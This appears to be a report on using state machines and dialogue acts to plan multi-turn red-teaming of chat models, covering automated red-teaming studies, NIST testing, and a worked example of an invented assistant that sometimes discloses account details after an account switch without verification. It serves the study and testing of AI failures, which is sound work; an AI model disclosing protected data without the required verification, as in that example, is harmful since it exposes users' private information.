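# State-machine models of dialogue for red-teaming conversational AI

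## Red-teaming, dialogue and state machines

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find and fix its flaws. The practice began in military war games, where a "red team" played the enemy, then spread to computer security and later to AI. To red-team a conversational AI, a tester attacks it with messages, and a person or a program decides whether its replies broke a rule. The system under test is called the target, and one user message and the target's reply are called a turn.

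State machines are an older idea from the theory of computing. A state machine describes something as a short list of situations it can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Testers who describe conversations this way can plan whole conversations in advance and track which ones they have tried.

### The same message in two conversations

A chat model answers from the whole transcript. Each time the user sends a message, the surrounding software gives the model the conversation so far, usually with the operator's own instructions at the top, and the model continues that text. Write x₁, x₂, x₃ for the user's first three messages and y₁, y₂ for the first two replies. The third reply then comes from a probability distribution

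p(y₃ | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃)

where the bar means "given". Change anything to the right of the bar, including a remark from several turns back, and the reply may change too.

Whether a reply is good also depends on the transcript. If an assistant may disclose account details only after the user gives a correct code, it should refuse a request for the balance before the code and answer the same request afterward. A tester who sends the request on its own tests only the case where the assistant should refuse.

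The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested chat applications on three everyday tasks in its ARIA pilot, one of which was to discuss a TV series without spoilers. In one of the test prompts that NIST (2025) published, the user asks about the plot of *Friends* but rules out anything beyond a certain episode. In another, the user asks who Monica's love interests are. A full answer to the second question is acceptable unless the user has already ruled out spoilers.

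NIST's glossary also distinguishes model testing, which evaluates an application with a pre-defined set of prompts, from red-teaming, which checks whether the application keeps to its guardrails when human testers prompt it adversarially or put it under stress. Guardrails, in NIST's sense, cover both what the application must withhold and what it must share, so a target that refuses everything also fails. Several of NIST's fixed prompts are clearly worded as follow-ups, so both kinds of testing can go beyond single messages, but only red-teamers can adapt to what the target has just replied. NIST asked its red-teamers in a questionnaire whether they had needed to change strategy along the way.

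Red-teamers who react to a system's answers may not always find more problems than a well-chosen list of fixed prompts. NIST gives example risk scores out of 10, where higher is worse. Based only on annotators' labels, a travel planner scored 0.72 on the fixed prompts and 3.52 under red-teaming, and a TV application scored 2.29 and 3.75. A meal planner, however, scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts and 3.74 under red-teaming. The comparison proves little, because it covers one application per task and the two scores rest on partly different questions.

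### One language model tests another

Human testing is slow and expensive, especially for long conversations. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model in place of human testers. (NIST's definition of red-teaming mentions only human testers, but researchers also use the term for automated testing.) The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. A second copy of Gopher, given different instructions, played the user. A smaller model, trained on labelled examples of offensive chat, judged whether the replies were offensive.

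Most of the paper concerns single questions. Half a million machine-written questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. When the researchers trained the question-writing model by rewarding it for eliciting offensive replies, the rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the same word. The training had reinforced one successful approach, so a high failure count can reflect the same failure repeated many times.

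Perez and colleagues then had the two models talk for up to eight turns, with the simulated user writing each message based on everything said so far and the target replying. They generated 4,000 conversations with each of four methods, three hostile and one friendly for comparison. Under all three hostile methods, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. They concluded that some harmful behaviour does not occur in the first turn and that finding it requires multi-turn tests.

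Perez and colleagues also found that the longer an unbroken run of offensive replies, the more likely the next reply was to be offensive. They concluded that a chatbot should cut such conversations short. They may be right, but this finding calls for more caution than the first, because a conversation with five offensive replies probably has an unusually provoking simulated user, who might well have drawn a sixth whatever the first five contained. To test whether the earlier replies themselves make later ones more likely to be offensive, one would have to keep the user's messages fixed and change only the target's earlier replies.

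The target was a 2021 model, so its failure rates carry no information about current systems. The experiment matters for later work because of its setup, in which one model plays the user, another is the target, and a separate component does the scoring. But the simulated user had only a general instruction to provoke, and the experiment didn't track which situations the conversations had reached. Four thousand conversations could therefore reach one situation a thousand times and never reach another.

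### What practitioners test

Four years later, multi-turn testing still seems uncommon. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, of whom 19 worked on single-turn tests and only three on multi-turn ones. The researchers found candidates through public datasets and papers, and the sample leans heavily towards universities, with 15 PhD students and only three people from industry. Company red teams mostly work in private, and we cannot tell from these interviews what they do.

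The study's main criticism is that practitioners overlooked three things. The first was context. They often picked test data for its size, availability or standing among other researchers, with little thought for where and why people would use the system. The second was interaction type, meaning the choice between an isolated message and an extended exchange. The third was whom a failure would hurt, which they seldom asked. Most assessed risk for a generic user and did not separately consider groups such as teenagers or older adults.

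The interviewees may focus on single messages partly because of how they picture red-teaming. Twenty of the 22 described it as exploration, a search through possible prompts for the ones that work. One called it "a very hard exploration problem", since the space to search is every possible combination of text and nobody will ever finish searching it. Another put coverage of the whole space of possible queries among the most important goals. That goal is reasonable, but nobody can say what fraction of all possible text a test set has covered. Several interviewees had also noticed that a large set may contain many prompts that differ by only a few words.

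Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that few of the people they interviewed looked for failures in longer conversations. The evidence that longer conversations expose more failures comes from earlier research they cite, not from the interviews. One report found that certain models were 71% more vulnerable after a five-turn exchange in English.

### Finite-state machines

If the space of all possible text is too big to cover, one can try to cover a smaller space instead, and a finite-state machine is one way to define it.

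A subway turnstile is the usual example of a state machine. It has two states, locked and unlocked, and two possible events, inserting a coin and pushing the arm. Pushing the arm of a locked turnstile does nothing, while inserting a coin unlocks it. Pushing the arm of an unlocked turnstile lets one person through and locks it again. Inserting another coin in an unlocked turnstile leaves it unlocked, and the passenger loses the coin. These four combinations of state and event describe the whole device, and an inspector could test them all in a minute.

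The same push has different effects in different states, much as the same request for a balance calls for different replies before and after the code. The machine's only memory is its current state. Two coins in a row buy only one passage through the turnstile because no state stands for "two coins paid". If another fact about the past matters, the designer has to add states to record it.

In a state-machine model of dialogue, a state is a summary of the conversation so far that should contain everything that matters for what comes next. A transition is a move from one state to the next, caused by the user's message and the target's reply together.

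### Dialogue systems that really were state machines

Engineers built many telephone and travel-booking systems as literal state machines. In these systems, the dialogue manager keeps track of where the conversation stands and decides what the system does next. The textbook chapter *Dialogue and Conversational Agents* describes the simplest kind with a toy airline system that asks for a departure city, a destination, a time, and whether the trip is a round trip. Each state is a question, and the caller's answer determines which transition the system takes. The system ignores or misunderstands anything that does not directly answer the current question.

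That design is rigid, but it meant the caller was always answering a known question, so engineers could tune the speech recogniser to expect, for instance, only city names. Most such systems also accepted a few commands, such as "help" or "start over", in every state. The chapter contrasts these systems with ELIZA, an early chat program that it describes as applying its rules only to the current sentence and keeping no state. Testing messages one at a time would have been enough for a program like that.

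A more flexible design keeps a form, or frame, with slots for the details of the user's task, such as the destination. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces this design to GUS, a travel-planning system from 1977. One can still read it as a state machine, since the pattern of filled and empty slots summarises the conversation so far. But the number of states grows quickly, a problem that eventually arises in any state model of a conversation. Four slots give 2⁴ = 16 patterns, and ten give 1,024.

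W3C's *SCXML Version 1.0* (2015) set a standard notation for state machines. The consortium's Voice Browser Working Group developed it, partly from an earlier language for controlling calls in voice applications. An SCXML file lists states and, under each state, the transitions that can leave it. When an event arrives, the software checks the current state's transitions and takes the first one that matches the event and whose condition, if it has one, is true. States can be nested. If nothing matches in the inner state, the software tries the transitions of the outer one, which is a convenient place to handle "help". If nothing matches anywhere, it discards the event.

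With a system like this, a tester can open the file and read off every state and transition. The file is the behaviour.

### A machine imposed from outside

A language model has no such file. No engineer has written down its states, and it may treat two conversations differently even if a tester has given them the same label. Some products put a scripted controller around a language model, but then only the controller has a state machine. Testers choose the states of a conversation with a chat model from outside the model, according to the rule they want to test.

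A state model of a chat model approximately describes its behavior but doesn't specify how it works. Unlike a turnstile, the target can reply differently to two conversations that the tester puts in the same state, because it responds to the full wording and the state records only a small part of it. Even an identical transcript may get different replies, since chat models commonly choose their words partly at random, as the Gopher chatbot did. And if the tester's states leave out something the target reacts to, such as how often the user has already asked, the tests may miss a failure that depends on it.

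A state machine gives the tester a space small enough to count. A tester who has tried 11 of the 12 transitions knows which one is left, at least among those in the state machine, while one who has tried 50,000 prompts doesn't know how much is still untested. The approach also directly addresses one of the three omissions in the interview study, because a test made of transitions always has multiple turns. It covers context only to the extent that the tester writes context into the states. It doesn't by itself identify who gets hurt, so the tester still has to decide which users to imagine.

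The method has five steps, each using the output of the one before. None of them obviously requires reading real users' conversations, which is a good part of the method's appeal.

1. Model the conversation. The tester writes down the states, the transitions between them, and what each party can do in a turn. For the last of these the tester uses dialogue acts, labels for what a message does (asking, disclosing, refusing) whatever its wording.

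2. Choose what to test. The tester picks paths, which are planned sequences of transitions with no wording yet. A common aim is coverage, for example that the tests together exercise every transition at least once.

3. Produce the conversations. A simulated user, usually a language model, turns each path into actual messages, and the target answers them. The target has not seen the plan and may not go along with it, so the trace, the record of the conversation that took place, can differ from the path.

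4. Judge the outcome. Something has to decide whether each conversation passed or failed, and testers call that something the oracle. It can be a person, a classifier or a simple mechanical check. People do not make the difficulty go away: in NIST's pilot, 111 of the 741 annotations that addressed whether an application had violated a guardrail came back as "unable to determine".

5. Estimate how often the target fails. This takes more than dividing failures by tests, because the tester chose the tests and real users will not choose the same ones. Perez and colleagues made the point about their single questions: if no test draws a harmful reply, that is evidence of low risk on the kind of cases tested. How far it holds for ordinary use depends on how much ordinary use resembles them.

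## Writing a conversation as states, turns and transitions

To write a conversation as a state machine, a tester has to fix five things:

- Q, a finite set of states;
- q₀, the state in which every conversation starts;
- A, the acts open to the user;
- R, the acts open to the target in reply;
- T, the transition relation, which is a list of the moves that can occur.

Each entry in T has four parts, (q, u, r, q′). If the user does u in state q and the target replies with r, the conversation moves to state q′. Each entry covers one turn, and a conversation is a chain of entries in which each starts in the state where the previous one ended.

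*Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (Taufer, Ng and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same notation for students working with a coding assistant. Each exchange is an arrow from one state to the next, labelled with the request, the response and the student's assessment of the response. The states describe the student's code, its output and its errors, so a state can describe something the conversation changes as well as summarize what was said.

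### The account example

This example again uses an assistant that may disclose account details only after a correct code, and each account has its own code. The user can ask for details of the current account (a), give its correct code (c) or switch to another account (s). The target assistant can refuse, disclose, or confirm that it has accepted a code or switched accounts. Every conversation starts in state U (unverified) and can move to V (verified) or X (violation).

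| State | User act | Target's reply | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | a | refuses | U |
| U | c | confirms | V |
| U | s | confirms | U |
| V | a | discloses | V |
| V | c | confirms | V |
| V | s | confirms | U |
| U | a | discloses (breaks the rule) | X |

The first six rows describe correct behaviour, and the seventh is the failure the tester is looking for. X has no rows of its own because the test ends when the conversation reaches it.

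The table leaves out many events, such as a user mistyping a code or asking about the weather. The target might also refuse in V, which NIST would count as a failure too, and a fuller model would give that refusal its own state. Any finite list of moves has gaps like these. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) uses eleven transitions to describe voice systems that can listen and speak at the same time, and it warns that they don't cover every conceivable event.

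Designers often add a catch-all state for messages that don't fit the others. The gym assistant in *A Low-Code Approach for the Automatic Personalization of Conversational Agents* (2026) has separate states for training plans and nutrition, and it sends everything else to a state named OtherQuestions, where a language model answers. This gives every message a state, but it groups all the conversations that the designer didn't foresee into one.

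### Why the relation is nondeterministic

Two rows of the table begin with U and a, so the relation is nondeterministic, meaning that the state and the user's act don't determine what happens next. The state, the act and the reply together do determine the next state, so a tester who reads the replies always knows which state the conversation is in.

A stricter definition can work when engineers write the state machine themselves. *CLARITY* (2025), which describes a clinical triage assistant, defines one function that gives a single next state for each state and input, and another that gives a single output text. Assuming a single next state is reasonable because the developers decide the routing, but the output function describes the system only approximately because some replies are sampled at random.

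A language model can't fit such a function mainly because its output is sampled. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services still give varying answers at temperature 0, even though that setting should make the output repeatable. According to *GYROval* (2026), the lab sent one request to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions.

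This happens mostly because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they go, so a different order can give a slightly different sum and occasionally a different token. When the lab switched to software whose results don't depend on the batch, all 1,000 completions were the same.

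These small differences matter most when the model's top choices for the next token have nearly equal probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that a token's probability varied significantly between runs if it was between 0.2 and 0.8, but hardly at all if it was near 0 or 1.

Refusals also vary between runs, so one refusal in state U can't show that the target always refuses there. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt with five random seeds, the numbers that initialize random sampling. At temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of prompts, depending on the model, got a refusal on some runs and compliance on others. At temperature 1, the range was 12% to 24%. Some of this variation came from inconsistent labelling by the judge, which accounted for at least 9 of one model's 81 changes at temperature 0.

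Wording adds more variation, since the act a covers thousands of different sentences.

Variation in results can also come from the tester's choice of states. If one state contains two situations in which the target behaves differently, the results will look random even if the target is consistent in each. The tester can fix this by splitting the state, but not by repeating the test.

### A fault that state U hides

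We now give the invented assistant a fault. After the user switches from a verified account to another one, the assistant discloses the new account's details in one request out of five, as though the old code still counted, and refuses the other four. It follows the rule in all other cases.

In the three-state machine, the conversation is in U at the beginning and again after c, s (give the code, then switch). A request at the beginning never succeeds, while the same request after c, s succeeds 20% of the time. The failure rate a tester measures for "a in U" therefore depends on the mix of tests. If a fraction m of the requests come after c, s, the expected rate is 0.2 × m. A tester who always asks at the beginning gets 0%, and one who splits the tests evenly gets about 10%, which is not the rate in either situation.

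A tester can also make every correct move in the table in a conversation that could not reveal the fault. The six-turn conversation a, s, c, a, c, s uses each of the first six rows exactly once, but it ends just after the switch, one message before the target could have disclosed anything it shouldn't.

The remedy is to split U. Let W mean "unverified, after a switch away from a verified account", and keep U for conversations in which the user has not yet given a code. A further switch leaves the conversation in W, since the user still hasn't verified the new account. The faulty assistant then behaves like this:

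| State | a | c | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | refuses, stays in U | moves to V | stays in U |
| V | discloses, stays in V | stays in V | moves to W |
| W | refuses 4 times in 5, stays in W; discloses 1 time in 5, moves to X | moves to V | stays in W |

Asking for details in W is now a separate item on the tester's list, and nobody can tick it off by asking at the start of a conversation. (A single try in W would still miss the fault four times out of five.)

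The assistant should behave identically in U and W. A tester who derives the states from the rule alone would have no reason to separate them, because the rule depends only on whether the user has verified the current account. The tester needs another source for W, such as a guess about what a system might get wrong or a state machine learned from the target's conversations.

### When a set of states is good enough

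A rule for assigning states is an abstraction, a function f that takes a full history h and returns a state. The abstraction is adequate if any two histories in the same state lead to the same future behaviour. In symbols, whenever f(h) = f(h′), then for every sequence of further user acts u₁, …, uₙ,

P(r₁, …, rₙ | h, u₁, …, uₙ) = P(r₁, …, rₙ | h′, u₁, …, uₙ)

where r₁, …, rₙ are the target's next n replies, written as acts. The three-state machine fails this test with a single further act. Take h as the empty history, h′ as c, s, and u₁ as a. The probability of disclosure is 0 on the left and 0.2 on the right.

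The condition has to cover whole sequences of messages because two histories can lead to the same next reply but different later ones. Suppose the fault appeared only after a second switch away from a verified account. The assistant would then answer any next message after c, s as it would at the start, and the replies would differ only if the user continued with c, s, a.

The replies only need to be the same kind of act. Two refusals match even if only one includes an apology, as long as the apology doesn't affect what comes later.

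Adequacy also depends on the target. For an assistant without the fault, U and W behave identically and the three-state machine is adequate, but the tester doesn't know in advance whether the assistant has the fault. A tester can disprove adequacy by finding two histories in one state that lead to different behaviour, but no finite number of tests can prove it. Small differences are especially hard to find. If the target disclosed once in a hundred requests, a tester would need about 300 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disclosure.

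*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) found that whether a production model refuses the same request can depend on the preceding turn. A state that records only what the user is asking for may therefore be too coarse.

Sometimes the designers' specification shows that a state's label is too coarse to predict what the chatbot can do next. *Structure Matters* (2026) describes a therapeutic chatbot with 12 named states. In the state where it asks how the user feels, it must receive at least two messages before it can move on, so its possible next moves depend on how many it has received there. A tester predicting the chatbot from outside therefore has to track the message count as well as the label.

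### The full history or a handful of labels

The safest choice is to define the state as everything said so far. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this and treats each new question or reply as an action. The state of the model that plays the user also includes its goal, while the target receives only the messages.

If the target has only the transcript to go on, this abstraction is adequate by construction, because no two different histories share a state. It is also useless for counting, because a conversation never returns to an earlier state and two conversations hardly ever reach the same one. Even if we ignore wording and record only the acts, the three user acts in the account example give 3⁶ = 729 different six-turn sequences.

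A small set of labels has the opposite problem. *PCTD* (2026) generates multi-turn dialogues for phone assistants with 11 states, including success, failure, clarification, silence and cancellation. *DuIVRS-2* (2026) uses four in a voice system that collects facts about businesses, where each state is a question and answers such as "yes" or "no" determine the next one. Such labels recur often, so they are easy to count. They work well for generating dialogues because the developers choose which states can follow which. A tester who applied *PCTD*'s labels to somebody else's chat model could not control those transitions, and "clarification" would cover conversations with very different histories.

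Most useful models lie in between and build the state from a few variables. The account example needs two yes/no variables:

- Has the user verified the current account?
- Has the user left a verified account since last giving a correct code?

Two yes/no variables define the first three states. Both are no in state U, only the first is yes in V, and only the second is yes in W. They can't both be yes, because a correct code resets the second variable to no. X is a separate state for conversations that have already failed.

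Each new variable multiplies the number of states, just as slots do in a travel-booking system. If the tester suspects that earlier refusals matter and records whether there have been none, one, two or more than two, the three live states become as many as twelve. A variable is worth adding if the target's behaviour depends on it, but the tester often has to guess whether it does.

### How much earlier turns contribute

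A state machine would need only a very small state if most messages made sense on their own. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) measures how much of what users ask for appears only in earlier messages. It covers 8,133 real English conversations with at least two user messages each, 670 from a private commercial collection and 7,463 from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations between volunteers and various models. The analysis uses only the users' messages.

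Tannenbaum searched each message for nine kinds of detail, such as a budget, a location, a correction or a comparison. He gives the invented example of a shopper who wants a light laptop for travel, then adds that it must cost no more than $900 and support Linux well, and finally rejects one option and asks which is better. The last message doesn't repeat the budget, but a sensible answer depends on it.

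If Dₜ is the set of kinds found in message t, the accumulated state after t messages is

Sₜ = D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ Dₜ

For a conversation of T messages, the kinds of detail found only in the history are those in Sₜ₋₁ but not in Dₜ, with t = T. The results were similar in the two collections:

| Finding | Commercial | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier messages contain a kind of detail that the last one lacks | 50.3% | 44.8% |
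| The last message adds a new kind | 17.9% | 19.3% |
| The last message contains every kind found in the conversation* | 26.1% | 26.2% |
| No single message contains every kind found* | 32.2% | 24.9% |

*Among the 456 commercial and 4,534 PRISM conversations with at least one kind of detail.

Longer conversations more often had a kind of detail that was missing from the last message. This was true of 36.5% of commercial conversations with two user messages and 72.2% of those with five or more. For PRISM, the figures were 26.3% and 71.0%. Tannenbaum warns that long and short conversations differ in other ways too, so length itself may not be the cause.

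In the study, the last message contained a median of 35.6% of the distinct content words that the user had written in a commercial conversation, and 36.4% in PRISM. These shares are low because last messages are short compared with whole conversations. A random sample of words as long as the last message would have contained 34.4% and 35.6%, respectively.

The main results are also limited because Tannenbaum's software looked for particular words and phrases, so it missed some details and misread others. It also couldn't tell whether an old detail still applied, because the accumulated state only grows. In the account example, such a state would be wrong in the same way as the faulty assistant, because it would still contain the correct code after the switch.

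Tannenbaum didn't rerun any message without its history, so his study can't show how much the answers would change. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* They had four models answer messages from real conversations in two public collections, with full, shortened or no history, and had another model compare the answers. Removing the whole history made the answers much worse. Keeping only the last exchange, or replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, often worked as well as the full transcript while using roughly an eighth as much text. They also estimated that 36.4% of follow-up messages could stand on their own.

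That result is encouraging for keeping the state small, but the comparison was about quality, and two equally good answers can still differ on the point a tester cares about. Keeping only the last exchange would also fail in the account example. If the user gives the code and then asks for details twice, the last exchange before the second request no longer contains the code, so the target would have no record that the user had verified the account.

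The same study reports a real failure similar to the invented one. A user asked for code that used one method of plotting complex data and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting from the old code that didn't belong in the new code. When the researchers removed the earlier reply, the model wrote correct code. Errors like this are a good reason for a tester to ask what should stop applying after a switch, and to give the period afterwards its own state.

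### Adding probabilities

The transition relation lists which transitions can happen but not how likely they are. A Markov decision process adds a probability P(q′ | q, u) of moving to each next state q′ when someone takes action u in state q, and a reward for reaching certain states. In a test, the actions are the user's acts, and the target's behaviour determines the probabilities. The tester can set the reward to 1 for reaching X and 0 otherwise.

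"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the conversation got there. In the account example, an adequate abstraction guarantees this because the state, the act and the reply determine the next state. In the three-state machine, P(X | U, a) depends on the history, since it is 0 at the start and 0.2 after a switch from a verified account. With W added, P(X | W, a) = 0.2 and P(W | W, a) = 0.8 regardless of what came before.

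With those numbers, a tester can work out which acts are most likely to expose the fault. In five turns, the best plan is to give the code, switch accounts and ask three times. The probability that none of the three requests exposes the fault is 0.8³ = 0.512, so the plan reaches X about 49% of the time. If the tester instead fixes how often a user chooses each act in each state, no decisions remain and the process becomes a Markov chain. The tester can then estimate how often conversations end in failure.

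### What the user cannot see

When the target can use tools, such as a program that looks up an order or changes an address, the transcript no longer contains everything that matters. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a shop in which a tool-using assistant serves customers. After each message, the assistant can make zero or more tool calls before it replies. The calls run on a database, and any changes persist into later turns. The assistant's history includes the calls and their results, but the user sees only the conversation.

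Two conversations can look identical to the user but be in different states. The standard model for this is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the user observes only signs of the state and keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state.

Suppose the tool that switches accounts in the example fails one time in ten, and the assistant confirms the switch anyway. After c, s, the user should believe with probability 0.9 that the conversation is in W and with probability 0.1 that it is still in V, with the old account open. The user asks for details, and the assistant discloses some without naming the account. In W this happens one time in five, and in V it always happens. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the assistant has broken the rule is

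(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.64

So there is about a one in three chance that the disclosure was legitimate. This assistant never refuses in V, so a refusal would have shown that the switch had worked.

One way to handle hidden states is to model them directly. *Turnslide* (2026), a method for generating training conversations, models the system behind the tools as a state machine. For example, a user may have to authenticate before an account balance can change. Language models write the machine in advance, and each sequence of tool calls drawn from it is valid by design.

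A tester who runs the target in a test environment can also read the tool log. Hashemi Rad and colleagues judge each conversation from the calls the assistant made and the final database, neither of which their simulated user can see. The simulated user should choose its acts from the conversation alone, as a real customer would, while the tester can use the log to determine the actual state at each turn. A tester who can reach a product only through its chat window has no log and can only infer the state from the conversation.

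## Labelling turns with dialogue acts

The account example needs only three user acts and three kinds of reply, which follow almost directly from its rule. For most assistants, the tester has to decide which acts belong in A and R. A person or a program then has to read each message and label it with the act it performs.

### From speech acts to dialogue acts

The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out in 1962 that people don't use sentences only to describe the world. An official who says "I pronounce you husband and wife" marries two people. The words may be out of place, but they aren't true or false. Commands, questions and apologies are actions too, and philosophers call all of these speech acts. John Searle later sorted them into five kinds, which Winograd (1987), in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*, lists as follows:

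- assertives commit the speaker to something being the case;
- directives try to get the hearer to do something, which includes answering a question;
- commissives commit the speaker to a future action;
- declarations make something true by announcing it, as in the marriage;
- expressives express a psychological state, as in an apology.

"It's time for lunch" can be an assertive or a directive, depending on who says it to whom, so the words alone don't determine the kind of act.

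Five kinds of speech act are too few for most tests. For instance, asking for account details and asking to switch accounts are both directives. Dialogue acts can make finer distinctions. In *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe them as a generalization of speech acts that also covers grounding, which means showing that one has understood. Their example is a restaurant recommender with eleven acts, some of which only the user or only the system can perform. Most of the acts carry content as well as a label. A user who wants Italian food near the museum performs inform(food = Italian, near = museum).

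Other schemes aim to work for any conversation. DAMSL, from 1997, was an influential early one, and its successors led to an international standard, ISO 24617-2. ISO (2020) published the current edition and confirmed it in May 2026. Earlier schemes cut a dialogue into grammatical units and attached one or more function labels to each, such as "request" or "answer" (Bunt, Petukhova and colleagues, 2015). In the standard, each act also has a dimension, the type of activity it belongs to. *Dialogue Act Annotation with the ISO 24617-2 Standard* (2017) lists nine dimensions, because people in a conversation give feedback, take turns and stall for time as well as pursuing the task. Users can select a subset of the standard's labels or add their own, so a tester could keep the general acts for refusing and confirming and add one for giving a code.

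In *Guidelines for using ISO standard 24617-2*, Bunt (2019) tells annotators to take the addressee's place and ask what the speaker is trying to achieve. For example, "Do you know what time it is?" has the form of a yes/no question but is usually a request for the time. This advice also works for a chat model, because the annotator can label a reply by how a user would take it without deciding whether the model has intentions.

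Bunt also recommends letting annotators look ahead in the dialogue when accuracy matters most. A tester can do this with a finished transcript, but a program that labels the target's reply during a test to choose the next message has no later turns to read, so its label will sometimes differ from the tester's.

### Acts that come in pairs

Some acts create an expectation about the next one. A question calls for an answer, and a proposal calls for an acceptance or a rejection. Linguists call these adjacency pairs. A tester can write a first draft of the transitions by listing, for each act that opens a pair, the acts that could close it.

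The second half doesn't always come immediately. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a phone call in which a travel agent is looking for a return flight on May 15. The client interrupts to ask what day of the week that is, the agent says it's a Friday, and the client considers staying until Sunday. The agent then has to go back to looking for a flight, now on a different date.

A state machine can handle such an interruption only if some state records that the first question is still open. Each further level of interruption needs more states, so a finite machine can track interruptions only up to a maximum depth. Beyond that depth, it has no record of what the conversation should return to.

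### A request as a state diagram

Winograd and Fernando Flores joined acts to states in a diagram of what can happen after one person, A, asks another, B, to do something. It has nine numbered states, and this table lists its main transitions:

| State | Act | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | A makes a request | 2 |
| 2 (request made) | B promises | 3 |
| 2 | B makes a counter-offer | 6 |
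| 2 | B declines | 8 (ended) |
| 6 (counter-offer made) | A accepts | 3 |
| 6 | A makes another counter-offer | 2 |
| 2 or 6 | A cancels | 8 (ended) |
| 3 (B committed) | B reports completion | 4 |
| 3 | B cancels | 7 (ended) |
| 3 | A cancels | 9 (ended) |
| 4 (completion reported) | A declares satisfaction | 5 (ended) |
| 4 | A rejects the report | 3 |

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital pharmacy for a drug. The pharmacy offers a smaller quantity, the nurse accepts, and the pharmacy reports that it has delivered the drug. The nurse finds the wrong dose and rejects the report. The pharmacy corrects the mistake and reports again, and the nurse is satisfied. The conversation has passed through states 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 3, 4 and 5.

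The states record who has committed to what. Cancelling always ends the conversation, but state 7 records that B broke a promise and state 8 that nobody had made one. The diagram contains nothing about drugs or doses, so it fits any request. Each row is a single act by one party, whereas a row in the account example combines the user's act with the target's reply.

Winograd describes an office messaging program, The Coordinator, that used this diagram. Someone answering a request saw a menu of the acts available in the current state, picked "Promise" or "Decline", and then typed any text they liked. The program never interpreted the text. A "Free-form" option covered messages that didn't fit any of the acts, and these left the state unchanged.

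In the Coordinator, senders chose the labels for their own messages, so nobody had to infer them. A red-teamer can also label the simulated user's turns in advance, because each act is planned before it is worded. The target's replies come without labels, so somebody has to add them afterwards.

Smith and Cohen, in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, object that finite-state models of dialogue usually don't define their acts or explain why one should follow another. The diagram has this weakness too, and any home-made list of acts is likely to share it. Smith and Cohen defined each act by the commitments it creates or removes, then followed the main paths through the diagram. By their definitions, B's refusal already frees A from any obligation, so A doesn't need to withdraw the request. They concluded that some of the diagram's arrows were correct, some were wrong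 and some were missing, which nobody could have determined without defining the acts.

### The Empathic Transaction Notation

At least one person has proposed a notation of this kind specifically for red-teaming. The Empathic Transaction Notation appears in a grant proposal on Manifund, a website where people seek funding for charitable projects. The applicant asks for $2,000 and two months to build tools for finding harm that develops over long, emotionally supportive conversations, such as a chatbot reinforcing a user's depressive thoughts.

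The notation labels each message with a typed act. U:V means the user discloses a vulnerability, and AI:e means the AI gives an empathic reply. A tester writes a conversation as a sequence of acts, so in U:V, AI:e, U:V, AI:e the user discloses a vulnerability twice and the AI replies with empathy each time. In this report's terms, the sequence is a path with the states left out.

The proposal's main argument for the notation is stability. Ordinary testers describe the conversation they want in plain language, and according to the applicant, small changes in phrasing produce very different behaviour. The notation is meant to provide a "rephrasing-invariant specification".

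In one sense this is true by definition, because U:V contains no wording, so rewording a message can't change it. But the target receives a particular sentence rather than U:V, and its reply may depend on the wording. The useful claim is that tests written in the notation give more consistent results than tests written in plain language. Checking this requires writing the same conversation both ways, generating many versions from each, and comparing how much the outcomes vary.

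The applicant planned to make this kind of comparison in the fifth and sixth weeks of the project. The proposal was online by June 2026. The claim is plausible, but no published results seem to exist as of October 2026.

*Do You Understand How I Feel?* (2026) goes further, though for a different purpose. It builds a probabilistic state machine of therapy from sessions already labelled with stages and dialogue acts, then compares the machine's transition probabilities with those in held-out sessions. This comparison checks whether the acts and states describe real conversations, which anyone designing a new notation should also want to know.

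### What a label leaves out

A label records the function of a message and little else. U:V could stand for a user mentioning a bad week at work or thoughts of suicide, and a good reply to the first could be dangerous in response to the second. AI:e covers both a warm answer and a stock phrase.

Labels are meant to drop a turn's wording, but this causes trouble when the rule or the target's behaviour depends on something the label drops. A tester can then split the act into narrower ones or record the missing property separately. *Do You Understand How I Feel?* does the latter by adding an estimate of the patient's valence (how positive or negative their emotion is).

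One message can also perform several acts. In the account example, a user might give the code and ask for the details in the same message. Splitting this into two turns doesn't work, because the target replies only once. The tester could add combined acts, but three basic acts give 2³ − 1 = 7 possible combinations even when order is ignored. Order often matters, because a code given before a switch belongs to a different account from one given after it.

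The ISO standard allows annotators to attach several labels to a message. The classifier in *The Behavior Gap* (2025) applies the standard's labels to replies by language-model agents and returns a list of all the acts it finds in each reply. The tester still has to decide which state such a list leads to.

### Measuring agreement

If two people label the same messages with the same instructions and often disagree, the labels are a poor basis for a state machine. The percentage of matching labels is a misleading measure, because some labels match by luck. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

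κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

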